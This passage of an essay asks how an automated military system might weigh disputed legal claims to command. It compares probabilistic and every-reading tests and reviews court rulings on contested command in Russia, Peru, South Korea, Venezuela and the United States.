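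A published sum would also be easier to criticise than many court opinions. Cox argues that judges who respond rationally to this kind of doubt often write opinions that do not fully match how they decided. A critic of the machine could see whether to dispute the weight it gave to purpose or the figure it gave for the support from practice.

### Asking whether every reading agrees

A different test uses no weights. A claimant is determinately in command only if every admissible reading of the law puts that claimant in command. If admissible readings differ on who commands, the output is "unsettled". In 1975 the philosopher Kit Fine developed a similar treatment of vague words, in which a person is definitely tall only if they count as tall under every reasonable cutoff for height.

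Neither the Speaker nor the Secretary passes the test, because competent lawyers can defend in good faith both the narrow sense of "Officer", which counts against the Speaker, and the broad sense, which counts against the Secretary. The system can still refuse the army chief of staff, who is not in command under any admissible reading.

The test can also approve some orders while the dispute continues. If the Speaker and the Secretary both order the air force to protect a damaged nuclear plant, the lawful commander has given the order, whichever of them that is. But if one admissible reading is that the whole Succession Act fails and nobody is in command, even a joint order lacks clear authority.

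The test is cruder than the weighted sum. If the sum gives a claimant 0.99, and the remaining 0.01 comes from one odd but defensible reading, the test returns "unsettled", as it would for an even split. A system that used only the test would fail to resolve disputes that hardly anybody finds difficult. The sum has the opposite fault, because at 0.51 it favours one claimant when the law may not.

### Even odds that research can and cannot change

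A belief of 0.5 can come from legal uncertainty or from legal indeterminacy. If a locked archive is certain to contain a clause on resignations, and the clause is equally likely to favor the president or the vice president, belief in each one's claim is 0.5 until somebody opens the archive, and then it becomes 0 or 1. If there is no such clause and the remaining arguments balance, belief is also 0.5, but more reading will not change it.

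In one of the two cases, a system with an hour to spare should send someone to the archive, but in the other it would do better to use the hour getting the claimants to accept a judge, a vote or a truce.

The system can show the difference by reporting three probabilities instead of one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the archive contains a clause that settles the dispute, that such a clause is equally likely to favour either claimant, and that the law is unsettled without one. The system could then report a 0.3 probability that the president determinately commands, 0.3 that the vice president does, and 0.4 that the question is unsettled. A search of the archive would change one of these to 1 and the other two to 0. If the search found no clause, the report would show that further searching could not settle the question.

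Dworkin would have objected to the third number, the 0.4 assigned to "unsettled." If hard cases nearly always have right answers, nearly all of that 0.4 belongs to one claimant or the other, and better legal argument might show which. Reporting "unsettled" therefore favors Hart's view over Dworkin's. The machine could avoid this by reporting only that it can identify no research likely to change its answer, which is more useful to a commander with an hour to act.

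### Scoring without an answer key

People who act on a machine's probabilities need to know how reliable those probabilities are. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the claims to which it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If half of a set of claims are true, a forecaster that answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling the true claims from the false ones.

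The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, also rewards telling true claims from false ones. For each forecast it takes the gap between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares it. The score is the average over *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. A forecaster that gives 0.9 to claims that come true nine times in ten, and 0.1 to claims that come true one time in ten, is also calibrated but scores 0.09. The score also rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance gets the best expected score by reporting 0.7.

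A forecast of rain can be scored against whether it rained, but nobody has an agreed list of outcomes for scoring the claim that the Speaker lawfully commands. Engineers might use court rulings instead, but that changes what the number means. Suppose the legal arguments are evenly balanced, but the judges' known sympathies give the Speaker a 90% chance of winning in court. A system that reports 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, while one that reports 0.9 has an expected squared error of 0.09. Training would therefore push the system towards 0.9 and teach it to predict court rulings.

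Rulings are also a poor test of whether the law was unsettled, because a court that decides a case picks a winner even if the law does not determine one. A ruling for the Speaker therefore does not show that a system was wrong to report the law as unsettled.

Engineers could test part of the skill more fairly. They could hide a decisive clause from the system, ask for its degree of belief, and compare the answer with what the clause says. For open questions, they could poll a varied panel of lawyers who have not seen the system's answer, and check whether the system predicts how they split. Such a split comes close to Gardner's definition of a hard question. A system that did well on this second test would be a calibrated forecaster of lawyers' opinions, which is useful as long as nobody mistakes 60% of lawyers believing that the Speaker commands for a 60% probability that the Speaker does.

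### When a model closes an open question

Most language models are not built to report a split between interpretations. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) write of "ambiguity collapse" when a model picks one of a term's several legitimate meanings and so bypasses the people who would normally argue about it. They attribute this partly to training that rewards confident answers and penalises hedging.

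Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the legal example of an insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, asked a language model about the ordinary meaning of the word. The model answered that it can be landscaping, although other prompts produced the opposite answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues question whether there is a correct meaning, whereas critics mostly ask whether models can reliably find it. A judge would normally compare the possible meanings and give public reasons for choosing one, which a higher court could reject, but the model's choice looked like a report of fact.

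People also settle the meaning of ambiguous words all the time, often badly, but according to the paper, a model does so at an enormous scale, in polished prose that users tend to treat as final, and usually without the named author or right of appeal that comes with a court's decision. All three differences would matter in an air force whose units ran the same model.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also disagree with He and colleagues, who treated models' differences over the wording of AI rules as inconsistency to reduce. Gur-Arieh's group sees these differences as a sign that reasonable people could read a rule in several ways. The group thinks complete agreement might even be worse, because it would hide the choice between readings. This seems right about open questions. When a question has a clear answer, though, disagreement means that some models are wrong, and the split does not show which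 kind of question it is.

One remedy they describe uses a model's inconsistency to identify borderline cases. Dave Wilner outlined a content-moderation system in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system marks the case as borderline and returns it to the people who write the policy. A military system could similarly put the succession question in 50 wordings and name no commander if the answers differed.

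That would catch some open questions but not all. A model may change its answer for reasons unrelated to law, such as the order of the options, and experiments have measured this instability. It may also give the same answer 50 times because its training data favoured one side. To find open questions reliably, the system would have to construct the best argument for each claimant and judge whether a competent lawyer could defend it, which again requires deciding which readings are admissible.

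### Who decides what is admissible

Lawyers also disagree about which readings are admissible. If Wildenthal, who dismissed the Secretary's argument, set the limit, the law might determinately put the Speaker in command, but if a typical group of succession scholars set it, the question would be unsettled. The test was supposed to avoid taking sides, yet its definition of a competent lawyer can decide the dispute.

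Its defenders can reply that every useful distinction has doubtful cases. The reading on which a general may annul the constitution is plainly inadmissible, and the broad and narrow senses of "Officer" have both had serious defenders since the 1790s. For readings in between, the system can report a conditional answer, such as that the Speaker commands unless a particular argument is admissible, and a court or legislature can then decide that narrower point. This works well if one of them has time, but in the first hour somebody still has to choose whether to act on the conditional answer.

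A claimant could also create disagreement deliberately. Suppose the law plainly favours the vice president, and the president pays 20 professors to write opinions saying the opposite. AI could produce hundreds more within a day. Under the every-reading test, a single opinion that passes as competent and sincere would change a clear answer to "unsettled". The weighted sum is harder to manipulate. If belief in the vice president's claim starts at 0.9, and a new theory that gives the claim no support gets a weight of 0.02, belief falls only to 0.882.

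The best defence against bought opinions is to judge their arguments instead of counting how many lawyers signed them, and to treat 20 opinions from one funder as one. The system could also give extra weight to readings that lawyers had published before the dispute began. This would work well for the succession clause, where the arguments are more than two centuries old, but badly for the unread letters, which nobody had written about. A rule that ignored every new opinion would also exclude a lawyer who had honestly found a decisive clause.

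The president in that example would benefit from an answer of "unsettled" because delay tends to help whoever already holds power. If the vice president orders the drones to help escort the president out of the palace and they wait for a clearer answer, the president stays. The same caution would stop the drones from surrounding the legislature on the president's orders, so it does not always help the same side. But someone who already holds the palace, the treasury and the broadcaster usually needs to give fewer new orders to stay in power.

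Degrees of belief allow a better response than freezing, because the system can demand more certainty for more dangerous orders. Let *p* be its belief in a claimant, *A* the harm of carrying out an order if the claimant has no authority, and *W* the harm of ignoring it if the claimant does. Carrying out the order has the lower expected harm when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *W*)

If wrongly bombing a country is 99 times as bad as wrongly failing to, the system needs a belief above 0.99 to carry out the order, and its 0.51 belief in the Speaker's claim is far too low. For an order to fly blood to a hospital, *A* might be 1 and *W* might be 9. That gives a threshold of 0.1, so the system should carry out such an order from either claimant.

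The response is only partial. High thresholds for bombing still keep the aircraft grounded on the night of the attack, as the Secretary wanted. Defenders can say that the aircraft can still take off the next day, whereas a dropped bomb cannot be recalled. But if the enemy is about to strike again, the harm from waiting may be just as irreversible, which raises *W* and lowers the threshold. Somebody has to estimate both harms, because the law specifies neither the harms nor the weights.

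### How soldiers treat doubtful orders

Armed forces already have a rule for soldiers who doubt an order, and it requires much less legal judgment. American soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders. The standard became prominent after US troops massacred villagers at My Lai, Vietnam, in 1968 and a court martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley. *The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas, 2026) explains that following orders is no defence if a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known the order was unlawful.

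In terms of degrees of belief, the rule requires refusal only when the soldier can be almost certain that an order is illegal. This makes sense when everybody knows who the commander is, since an army could not function if each soldier refused orders on a 60% suspicion. It does not help pilots choose between the Speaker and the Secretary, because neither one's claim to command is manifestly false. If the pilots gave both the usual benefit of the doubt, they would have to obey the order to bomb the country and also the order to stay on the ground. The rule can still exclude an order because of its content, so a pilot or a drone should refuse to fire on civilians whichever claimant gives the order.

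Shulkitas addresses a different problem, that an order may be lawful and still, together with many others, weaken the constitution. Officers who refused every such order would be putting their judgment above the elected government's. He proposes "deliberative friction", under which an officer with a credible constitutional concern must send it in writing to the commander, with a copy to an inspector general, an internal watchdog. The commander still decides whether to go ahead. An institution that collects these objections may notice a pattern that a single officer, who usually sees only a fragment of what is happening, could miss.

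The proposal assumes a single authorised commander, so it would not settle a contest between two. A machine could still keep the kind of written record it describes. Before acting or declining to act, the machine could log both claimants' orders, how strongly it believes each claim, the legal readings on which they differ and any research that might change its view. It could send the log at once to both claimants, Congress and the courts, so that neither claimant could later pretend the law had been clear.

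An officer's signed objection also carries weight because the officer can be questioned about it and has a career to lose. A system's log would need a person responsible for it to have similar force.

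## What courts and armies did when command was disputed

Armies have several times had to choose between people who each claimed to command them under the same constitution. Courts ruled on some of those disputes, occasionally within hours but more often months later. Readers can compare those rulings with what the law seemed to require on the first day and with what the soldiers did.

### Russia: a ruling within hours

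On the evening of September 21, 1993, President Boris Yeltsin announced on television that he was dissolving parliament by Decree 1400 and calling elections for a new one. He and parliament had been in dispute for more than a year over economic reform and how much power each should have. The constitution was a Soviet-era text that parliament had amended hundreds of times. Under Article 121-6, a president could not use his powers to dissolve or suspend any lawfully elected body, and if he did, those powers would "cease immediately".

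The Constitutional Court of the Russian Federation (1993) met the same night and found, by nine votes to four, that Yeltsin's decree and speech violated the constitution and were grounds for removing him. Parliament declared that his powers had ended, and Vice President Alexander Rutskoi took over as acting president and named his own defence minister.

A group of Russian and Spanish constitutional scholars writing under the name Vronsky (1993) described two opinions of the decree. Some people considered it an outright coup. Others thought it was justified because voters had elected Yeltsin in 1991 and about 59% had expressed confidence in him in a referendum in April 1993. The second opinion is hardly a reading of Article 121-6, since it places the voters' support above the article. The group concluded that Yeltsin had at the very least acted outside the constitution.

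A system using only the law that evening could have determined with near certainty that the decree was illegal, but determining who commanded the army would have been harder. If "cease immediately" took effect by itself, Rutskoi became commander in chief as soon as Yeltsin dissolved parliament. But another article required a two-thirds vote of the Congress of People's Deputies, the larger assembly above the regular parliament, to remove a president. If that procedure applied, Yeltsin kept command until the Congress voted to remove him, even though his decree was void. The Court mentioned both routes but did not choose between them. The system could still have refused any order to close parliament, because such an order was illegal whichever man was president.

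Defence Minister Pavel Grachev sided with Yeltsin but kept most of the army out of the dispute for nearly two weeks. On October 3, armed supporters of parliament broke through a police cordon, seized the mayor's offices and attacked the television centre. Yeltsin went to the defence ministry that night and found the generals reluctant to act. Grachev would not use tanks in Moscow without a written order. Yeltsin signed one, and on October 4 the tanks shelled the parliament building. By the official count, the fighting killed 147 people. Yeltsin suspended the Court on October 7, and in December a referendum approved a new constitution that gave the president much more power.

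Russia is evidence against the view that officials should leave such questions to the courts. The judges ruled quickly, on a fairly clear text and by a comfortable majority, but the army ignored them. It may have done so partly because Yeltsin's supporters no longer regarded the Court as neutral. In March, its chairman, Valery Zorkin, had condemned a speech by Yeltsin before the president's office published the decree announced in the speech. In a report, the French Sénat called the Court a "contested arbiter".

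The episode only weakly supports the view that success makes the law. Yeltsin's victory explains why Russians have lived under the 1993 constitution ever since, but it does not show that the legality of Decree 1400 was an open question in September. If anything, it supports Dworkin's claim that a legal answer can be correct at the time and still not prevail. The generals' hesitation also matters for automated forces, because on the night of October 3 a few hundred machines that obeyed either side without hesitating might have decided the outcome before Grachev had his order in writing.

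### Peru: a refusal without a vote

Peru's constitution allows the president to dissolve Congress if it has censured two cabinets or "denied its confidence" to them. Congress had refused confidence to one cabinet in 2017. On September 30, 2019, Prime Minister Salvador del Solar requested its confidence again, this time over a plan to change how Congress chose Constitutional Court judges. The government wanted to stop the selection then under way. Congress elected one new judge and, a few hours later, voted to grant confidence.

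President Martín Vizcarra declared that electing the judge had been a "factual" denial of confidence, and dissolved Congress. The members who stayed in the chamber voted to suspend him for a year and swore in Vice President Mercedes Aráoz as acting president.

Vizcarra and Congress disagreed about what counts as a denial of confidence. Congress later told the Tribunal Constitucional, Peru's constitutional court, that it could grant or refuse confidence only by an express vote of the full chamber. Vizcarra held that Congress refuses confidence when it goes ahead with what the government has asked it to stop, however it votes afterwards. The constitution does not specify how Congress must express a refusal. Congress's reading was closer to the ordinary meaning of "deny", since people do not usually say that a chamber has denied something it has just voted to grant. But a request for confidence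 would be pointless if Congress could grant it and still do as it liked, so Vizcarra had the better argument from purpose.

That night, before any court had ruled, the commanders of the armed forces and the head of the police met Vizcarra at the presidential palace, and the government announced that they recognised him as their supreme chief. Aráoz resigned the next day.

Pedro Olaechea, who presided over the congressional committee that stays in session during a dissolution, sued on October 10. On January 14, 2020, the Tribunal Constitucional rejected the claim four to three and accepted that Congress could deny confidence through its conduct. Urviola Hani, a former president of the court, complained that the majority had predictably avoided ruling on the dissolution decree itself. The court published its judgment on January 23, three days before Peruvians elected a new Congress.

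Six of the seven judges were due for replacement through the same selection process that had started the dispute. By January they also knew that the country had gone without a full Congress for more than three months and that an election was days away. If one judge in the majority had changed sides, the court would have ruled that the Congress voters were about to replace still existed. The timing may not have influenced any of the judges, but a machine trained on the ruling could not separate the legal reasoning from the consequences of deciding the other way.

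On September 30, a system could reasonably have given the two readings of "denied" equal odds. Its belief in Vizcarra's command should have been higher than that, because he could still be president even if the dissolution was void. Congress had suspended him for "temporary incapacity", although he was in good health and at work, so a lawyer could doubt the suspension too. Suppose the system gave a 60% chance that the suspension was invalid if the dissolution was. Its belief that Vizcarra was in command would then be

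0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

An order to guard the border depended only on Vizcarra being in command, which had a probability of 0.8 in this calculation. An order to clear the chamber also depended on the dissolution being valid, which had a probability of 0.5. The commanders gave the same answer for both orders, but a machine that reported degrees of belief could have treated them differently.

Peru's crisis therefore strongly supports that approach. It also supports the success view, in the kind of case where that view is strongest. Both claimants relied on the same unclear words, and the dispute was practically over once the commanders had chosen a side. Four of the seven judges then agreed with the commanders.

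### South Korea: an order that soldiers carried out slowly

Late on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. A military decree banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly, and soldiers went to the Assembly building in Seoul. Under the constitution, a majority of all members can request the end of martial law, and the president "shall comply". At about one in the morning, the 190 members who had got inside voted unanimously to make that request. About three and a half hours later, Yoon announced that he would lift martial law.

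The law was clear that night. The constitution lets a president under martial law take special measures over the government and the courts, but not over the Assembly. After the vote, Yoon had no serious argument for continuing. Because he was still commander in chief, a machine that checked only who had given an order, and not what the order required, would have helped to close the Assembly when it should have refused.

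The soldiers broke windows and entered the National Assembly building but did not remove its members, although the Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had told commanders to have them dragged out. The Court partly credited the soldiers and police for the vote to lift martial law, because they had carried out their orders only half-heartedly. Engineers would normally regard half-hearted obedience in a machine as a fault, and it is hard to see how anyone could specify it in advance.

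Even a respected court with a strong case before it can need months to rule. The Assembly impeached Yoon on December 14, which suspended him from office, and the Court removed him unanimously on April 4, 2025. The case took 111 days, according to USALI's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, compared with 63 days for a presidential impeachment in 2004 and 91 days for one in 2017.

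### South Korea: 192 votes

Yoon's suspension made Prime Minister Han Duck-soo acting president. On December 27, the Assembly impeached Han as well, with 192 votes out of 300. According to JURIST's *South Korea Constitutional Court reinstates impeached prime minister Han as acting president* (2025), it did so partly because Han had vetoed a bill for a special investigation of Yoon and had refused to appoint three Constitutional Court justices whom the Assembly had chosen.

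The constitution requires a majority of all members, or 151 votes, to impeach most officials, but two thirds, or 200, to impeach "the President". The 192 votes were enough if Han counted as prime minister and eight too few if he counted as president. The case resembles that of the six unread resignation letters, except that everybody agreed on the number of votes and disagreed about which threshold applied.

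According to The Korea Times (2025), the Assembly's lawyers argued for the threshold that applies to cabinet members, and Han argued for the two-thirds threshold that applies to presidents. Ordinary meaning favours the Assembly, since a prime minister who stands in for a president does not become one. The purpose of the two-thirds rule is less helpful because it could support either side. The rule may exist to protect the voters' choice, in which case Han did not need it because nobody had elected him. But it may instead exist because losing the head of government is dangerous for a country, and then it matters little how Han got the job.

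A system reading only the law could have assigned a probability of perhaps 60% or 70% to 151 votes being enough to impeach Han. That would have left considerable doubt about who commanded an army that faces North Korea. If impeachment required 200 votes, Han was still acting president, and Finance Minister Choi Sang-mok, who was next in line, had no authority to give orders.

The armed forces never had to choose between Han and Choi, because Han announced that he would step aside to avoid adding to the confusion and would wait for the Constitutional Court. Choi took over as the country's sole commander, although lawyers could not agree on whether he was the right one.

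The Court ruled on March 24, 2025, 87 days after the vote by Asia Business Daily's count. Five of the eight justices rejected the impeachment on its merits and one voted to remove Han. The other two, Cheong Hyung-sik and Cho Han-chang, thought the case should never have reached the Court because the Assembly had needed 200 votes. The justices therefore split six to two on the threshold. According to The Korea Times, the majority reasoned that the threshold for impeaching an acting president should be the same as for any cabinet member. Han returned to work as acting president that day.

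Asia Business Daily's *Ruling on Opposition's 'Korea Impeachment Quorum' Jurisdiction Dispute, 6 to 2 'Dismissed'* covers a second ruling, on April 10. Lawmakers from Yoon's party had argued that the Speaker violated their right to deliberate and vote by applying the lower threshold. The Court dismissed the claim by six votes to two, partly because the lawmakers had abstained. The two dissenters thought the question was so exceptional that the Assembly should have properly debated it first.

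Choi had filled two of the empty seats on the Court on December 31, while he was acting president, and one of his appointees was Cho Han-chang. If Cho was right that the Assembly had needed 200 votes, Han had never lost the office, and Choi had no power to appoint Cho. Courts usually avoid such conclusions by upholding the acts of an official whom everyone accepted at the time. But the case shows how hard it is to keep judges outside a dispute over command, a problem much like the one that worried Taney in *Luther v. Borden*.

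Han's case supports the policy of deferring to courts more strongly than any of the other disputes. The legal question was open, the justices disagreed about it, and both sides accepted the result. The policy worked because Han had decided to accept the Court's ruling before he knew what it would be. If he had kept giving orders during the 87 days before the ruling, the army would have had to choose whom to obey without the Court's help, as Peru's army did.

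### Venezuela and the gold in London

Nicolás Maduro began a second term as president of Venezuela in January 2019, after a May 2018 election that Britain and many other countries considered deeply flawed. Juan Guaidó, the president of the National Assembly, took an oath as interim president on January 23. He relied on Article 233 of the constitution, under which the Assembly's president takes over if a president-elect becomes permanently absent before taking office.

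As Caracas Chronicles' *What the Venezuelan Constitution Says When the President is Absent* (2026) notes, Guaidó's supporters applied the rule on presidential absence by analogy. Maduro had not died, resigned or disappeared, but they argued that without a valid election there was no president-elect, so the office was as empty as if he had. Maduro's side answered that he had won the election and taken the oath, and Venezuela's highest court agreed with him. An AI system would have found that the text was against Guaidó and that much of his case depended on whether the 2018 election was genuine, which constitutional law could not establish. The generals declared for Maduro the day after Guaidó claimed the presidency, and Guaidó never commanded the army.

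The UK Supreme Court then reached the opposite result in *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”*. The Bank of England held about 31 tonnes of Venezuelan gold. Both men had appointed boards to run Venezuela's central bank, and each board gave the Bank of England instructions about the gold. Five justices ruled unanimously on December 20, 2021, almost three years after Guaidó's oath.

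Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court allows appeal in part in Venezuela gold case* explains that the British government decides whom to recognise as a foreign head of state, and British courts treat its statement as conclusive under the "one voice" principle. The government had recognised Guaidó, so the justices treated him as head of state without deciding who was president under Article 233.

The UK Supreme Court left open whether British judges should recognise Venezuelan rulings that had annulled Guaidó's appointments. According to Deka Chambers' *Should the judgments of the Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal of Justice be recognised* (2023), the Court of Appeal refused to recognise them in 2023 because they rested on Maduro being president. By then, opposition lawmakers in Venezuela had voted to end Guaidó's interim government.

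A machine that predicts court rulings would have correctly forecast that judges would recognize Guaidó in London and Maduro in Caracas. The British approach, like Taney's, leaves the choice to the judges' own government. This rule works for a bank that needs to know whose instructions to follow, but it would be useless to a Venezuelan soldier, whose own government was the one in dispute.

Neither board got the gold. In January 2026, City AM's *Future of Bank of England’s Venezuelan gold back in spotlight* valued it at $4.8 billion and reported that Britain did not intend to recognise the new leadership in Caracas either. On October 28, the government in Caracas was still demanding the gold's return, according to Jamaica Observer's *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold* (2026).

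### Venezuela after Maduro's capture

US forces captured Maduro on January 3, 2026, and took him to New York for trial. The same day, five judges of Venezuela's Tribunal Supremo de Justicia (2026) ordered Vice President Delcy Rodríguez to exercise all the powers of the presidency and had the military high command notified. They acted without waiting for anyone to bring a case.

The constitution distinguishes temporary from permanent presidential absences. If the absence is temporary, the vice president stands in for up to 90 days, and the Assembly can add another 90. If it is permanent and begins in the first four years of a term, the vice president stands in while the country holds an election within 30 days. Maduro's absence began in the first four years of his term, but the judges called it "forced", a word found in neither rule, and expressly declined to say whether it was temporary or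 permanent.

For the first hours, soldiers did not need to know whether Maduro's absence was temporary or permanent, because Rodríguez was in charge either way. She would therefore have passed a test that requires every admissible reading of the law to agree. The one serious difficulty was the 2024 election. Hernández (2026), in *Constitutional Authoritarian Populism in Venezuela after Maduro*, argues that the opposition candidate Edmundo González won it by a wide margin and that the electoral council ought to declare him president. If that reading is admissible, there was no undisputed legal commander even on January 3. The council had declared Maduro the winner, so a machine would have needed the vote tallies as well as the constitution to judge who had won.

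The military endorsed the ruling on January 4, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Venezuelan military recognises Maduro's VP Delcy Rodríguez as acting president* (2026). GNA's *Rodríguez takes command of Venezuela’s armed forces* (2026) reports that she formally took command on January 28, at a ceremony where the defence minister said the entire armed forces swore loyalty to her.

Her legal position then weakened as time passed, although the text had not changed and no rival commanded troops. If the absence was permanent from the start, Venezuela should have held an election by early February. If it was temporary, even the longest period the constitution allows ran out on July 3, as ABC News' *As her 180-day mandate expires, Venezuela's acting leader defends quake response* (2026) noted that day. Caracas Chronicles had argued in March that an election must follow within 30 days of that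 period's end and that the constitution allowed no other solution.

There was no election. In early September, Rodríguez and President Trump each said that the country was not ready for one, according to Acento's *¿Habrá elecciones en Venezuela?*. On October 29, she promised elections but set no date, MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026) reports. Three lawyers had asked the Supreme Tribunal on July 20 to make the Assembly declare the presidency vacant, or to call elections itself. One of them, César Pérez Vivas, returned to the court with colleagues on November 9 to demand a ruling, according to Prado (2026), *Pérez Vivas y otros juristas exigen al TSJ pronunciarse sobre vacante presidencial*. By then the judges had gone 112 days without responding, although in January they had acted in less than a day.

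Pérez Vivas calls Rodríguez an illegal occupant of the presidency. The constitution supports him more clearly on the duty to hold an election than on command. Under the rule for a permanent absence, the vice president stays in charge until a new president takes office, so a lawyer could argue that Rodríguez is breaking her duty to hold an election but is still the lawful commander. The government can also point out that the constitution leaves it to the Assembly to decide when a long absence has become permanent, and the Assembly, over which her brother Jorge Rodríguez presides, has not made that decision. The first argument is respectable, but the second would let a friendly majority suspend the time limit indefinitely by never voting.

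A machine that followed the highest court would have obeyed Rodríguez in January and would still be obeying her, because the ruling has no end date. Hernández says the same chamber of the court did something similar in 2013, when it let Maduro, then vice president, govern while President Hugo Chávez was ill in Cuba, without declaring the presidency vacant. A system that knew this history could have predicted the 2026 ruling quite easily, but it would have been predicting what suited the government. Events in Venezuela therefore support the every-reading test, within narrow limits, and count against relying on courts that are not independent.

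### The United States: the meaning of "regular forces"

The American dispute was about whether the President or the governor of Illinois commanded several hundred part-time soldiers. Nobody doubted who held either office. A state's National Guard answers to its governor until the President calls it into federal service. One statute allows this if there is an invasion, if there is a rebellion or the danger of one, or if the President is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law.

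On October 4, 2025, the Trump administration called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard to protect immigration officers in the Chicago area, over the objection of Governor JB Pritzker. The state and the city of Chicago sued, and on October 9 District Judge April Perry blocked the deployment. The appeals court then ruled, as the ACLU describes it, that the President could take control of the troops but could not deploy them. They stayed at their bases. For more than two months, Trump commanded them while a court order barred him from using them as he had intended.

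Both lower courts rejected the claim that there was a rebellion, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court rules against Trump in National Guard case* (2025). Most of the argument in this and similar cases was about how badly things must be going before a President is "unable" to execute the law. In late October, after a law professor had raised the point in a brief, the Supreme Court turned to the next few words and asked both sides what "regular forces" meant.

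If the phrase means the civilian officers who regularly enforce federal law, a President can call up the Guard when immigration agents cannot enforce the law on their own. If it means the full-time military, the test is much harder to meet, because the President must be unable to execute the law even with the army and must also have legal authority to use the army for that purpose. The Posse Comitatus Act generally forbids using the army to execute the law.

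On December 23, the Court voted six to three against letting the deployment go ahead (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago*, 2025). Its unsigned opinion in *Trump v. Illinois* held that the phrase "likely refers to the regular forces of the United States military" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Conservative Justices Split on Denying Trump Guard Deployment*, 2025). The six conservative justices split evenly. This was an emergency order, and the word "likely" means the Court could still reach a different conclusion in a full case.

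The administration complied. SCOTUSblog expected the order to make similar deployments harder in cities such as Portland. On December 31, Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, but warned that it might return. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result, had pointed out that the order might lead presidents to use the regular military more often because it made the Guard harder to use.

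On October 4, a system given every earlier ruling would probably have concentrated on "unable" and "rebellion", as most of the lawyers did. The decisive phrase had been in the statute books for over a century, but hardly anyone had argued about it. This partly supports Dworkin, because lawyers found a better argument by reading existing law more closely. It also means that a machine's estimate can be badly wrong even when it weighs all the published arguments correctly. A system that reported a 60% chance for the President that day could have allowed for an argument nobody had made yet only by attaching more uncertainty to that figure.

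The episode also supports deference to courts because, unlike in Moscow, the President, the governor and the troops all accepted that the Supreme Court could decide the matter, and they would all keep their posts whatever it decided.

### How the rulings compare

Time in the table is measured from the first order or oath that conflicted with another claim to power. For Venezuela in 2026, it is measured from Maduro's capture, because no rival gave the army orders.

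| Episode | Days until the ruling | Court's split | Did the ruling govern the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, Decree 1400 | 0 | 9 to 4 | No. Tanks shelled parliament 13 days later |
| Peru, dissolution of Congress | 106 | 4 to 3 | No. The army had chosen on the first night, and the court agreed |
| South Korea, martial law | 122 | 8 to 0 | Partly. It removed Yoon, but martial law had ended within hours |
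| South Korea, threshold for impeaching Han | 87 | 6 to 2 | Yes. Han returned to office the same day |
| Venezuela, Maduro and Guaidó (British court) | 1,062 | 5 to 0 | Not for command. It affected only the gold |
| Venezuela, after Maduro's capture | 0 | 5 to 0 | Partly. The army followed it, but it left the length of Rodríguez's term open |
| United States, Illinois National Guard | 80 | 6 to 3 | Yes. The deployment did not go ahead |

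Rulings decided the outcome in South Korea and the United States, where the people who might lose had already accepted the court's authority. A fast ruling did not make obedience more likely. Of the two courts that ruled on the first day, one was powerless and the other ruled as the government wished. A large majority did not help much either, since Russia's judges were less divided than the American ones. On the first day, a machine could look for acceptance of the court's authority, for example in Han's announcement. It would find this more easily in public statements than in the constitution.

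The episodes also test a fixed list of tie-breaking rules, such as the earlier example that puts court judgments first, then statutes, then the previous officeholder. If each army's drones had followed that list, the previous-officeholder rule would have made them obey Vizcarra in Peru, as the army did and the court later approved. In South Korea, the same rule would have made them wait for orders from Han, who had stopped giving any, and ignore Choi for 87 days. In Illinois, they would have had to apply the statute and decide what "regular forces" meant. The list would have done best in Russia, where it would at least have stopped the drones from helping to close parliament, though it might also have put them on the losing side of a battle with tanks.

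Five hand-picked countries cannot show how often any of this happens. They were chosen because the conflict was open, a court ruled and the records are good, each of which is unusual. Another selection would give different proportions. In Ivory Coast in 2010, the Constitutional Council declared Laurent Gbagbo re-elected, and his rival Alassane Ouattara took power after months of fighting. In Kenya in 2017, the Supreme Court annulled the sitting president's re-election, and the country voted again within two months. The cases establish that an army can ignore a prompt and fairly clear ruling, and that a divided court can settle an open question peacefully. An engineer estimating the odds for a particular country would need to know about all the disputes there that never reached a court, including those in which one side quietly gave up.

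## What experiments show about language models and disputed law

Researchers have asked language models for legal decisions hundreds of thousands of times, often in disputes that had divided real judges. None of the experiments described here was about who commands an army, but they are relevant to that problem as long as three questions stay separate: whether a model follows a clear rule, whether it gives the same answer when somebody rewords the question, and whether its answer is right when experts disagree.

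Researchers can score a test of rule-following against the rule, and they can test stability by comparing a model's answers with one another. But questions that split the experts have no answer key, so many researchers use the court's ruling instead. If the judges voted two to one, however, the "correct" answer would have been reversed if one judge in the majority had changed their mind, even with the same law and arguments. *Caveat Lector* (2024) points out that comparing the model with human lawyers does not help either, because somebody would have to evaluate the lawyers' answers too, and several different answers may be legally viable.

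Experts can at least say which of two answers they prefer. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), professors of contract law chose between answers by their colleagues and answers by models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, did better than all but one of the professors. This is good evidence that models write good legal answers, but well-argued cases for the Speaker and for the Secretary of State could both win such comparisons.

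### Following a clear rule

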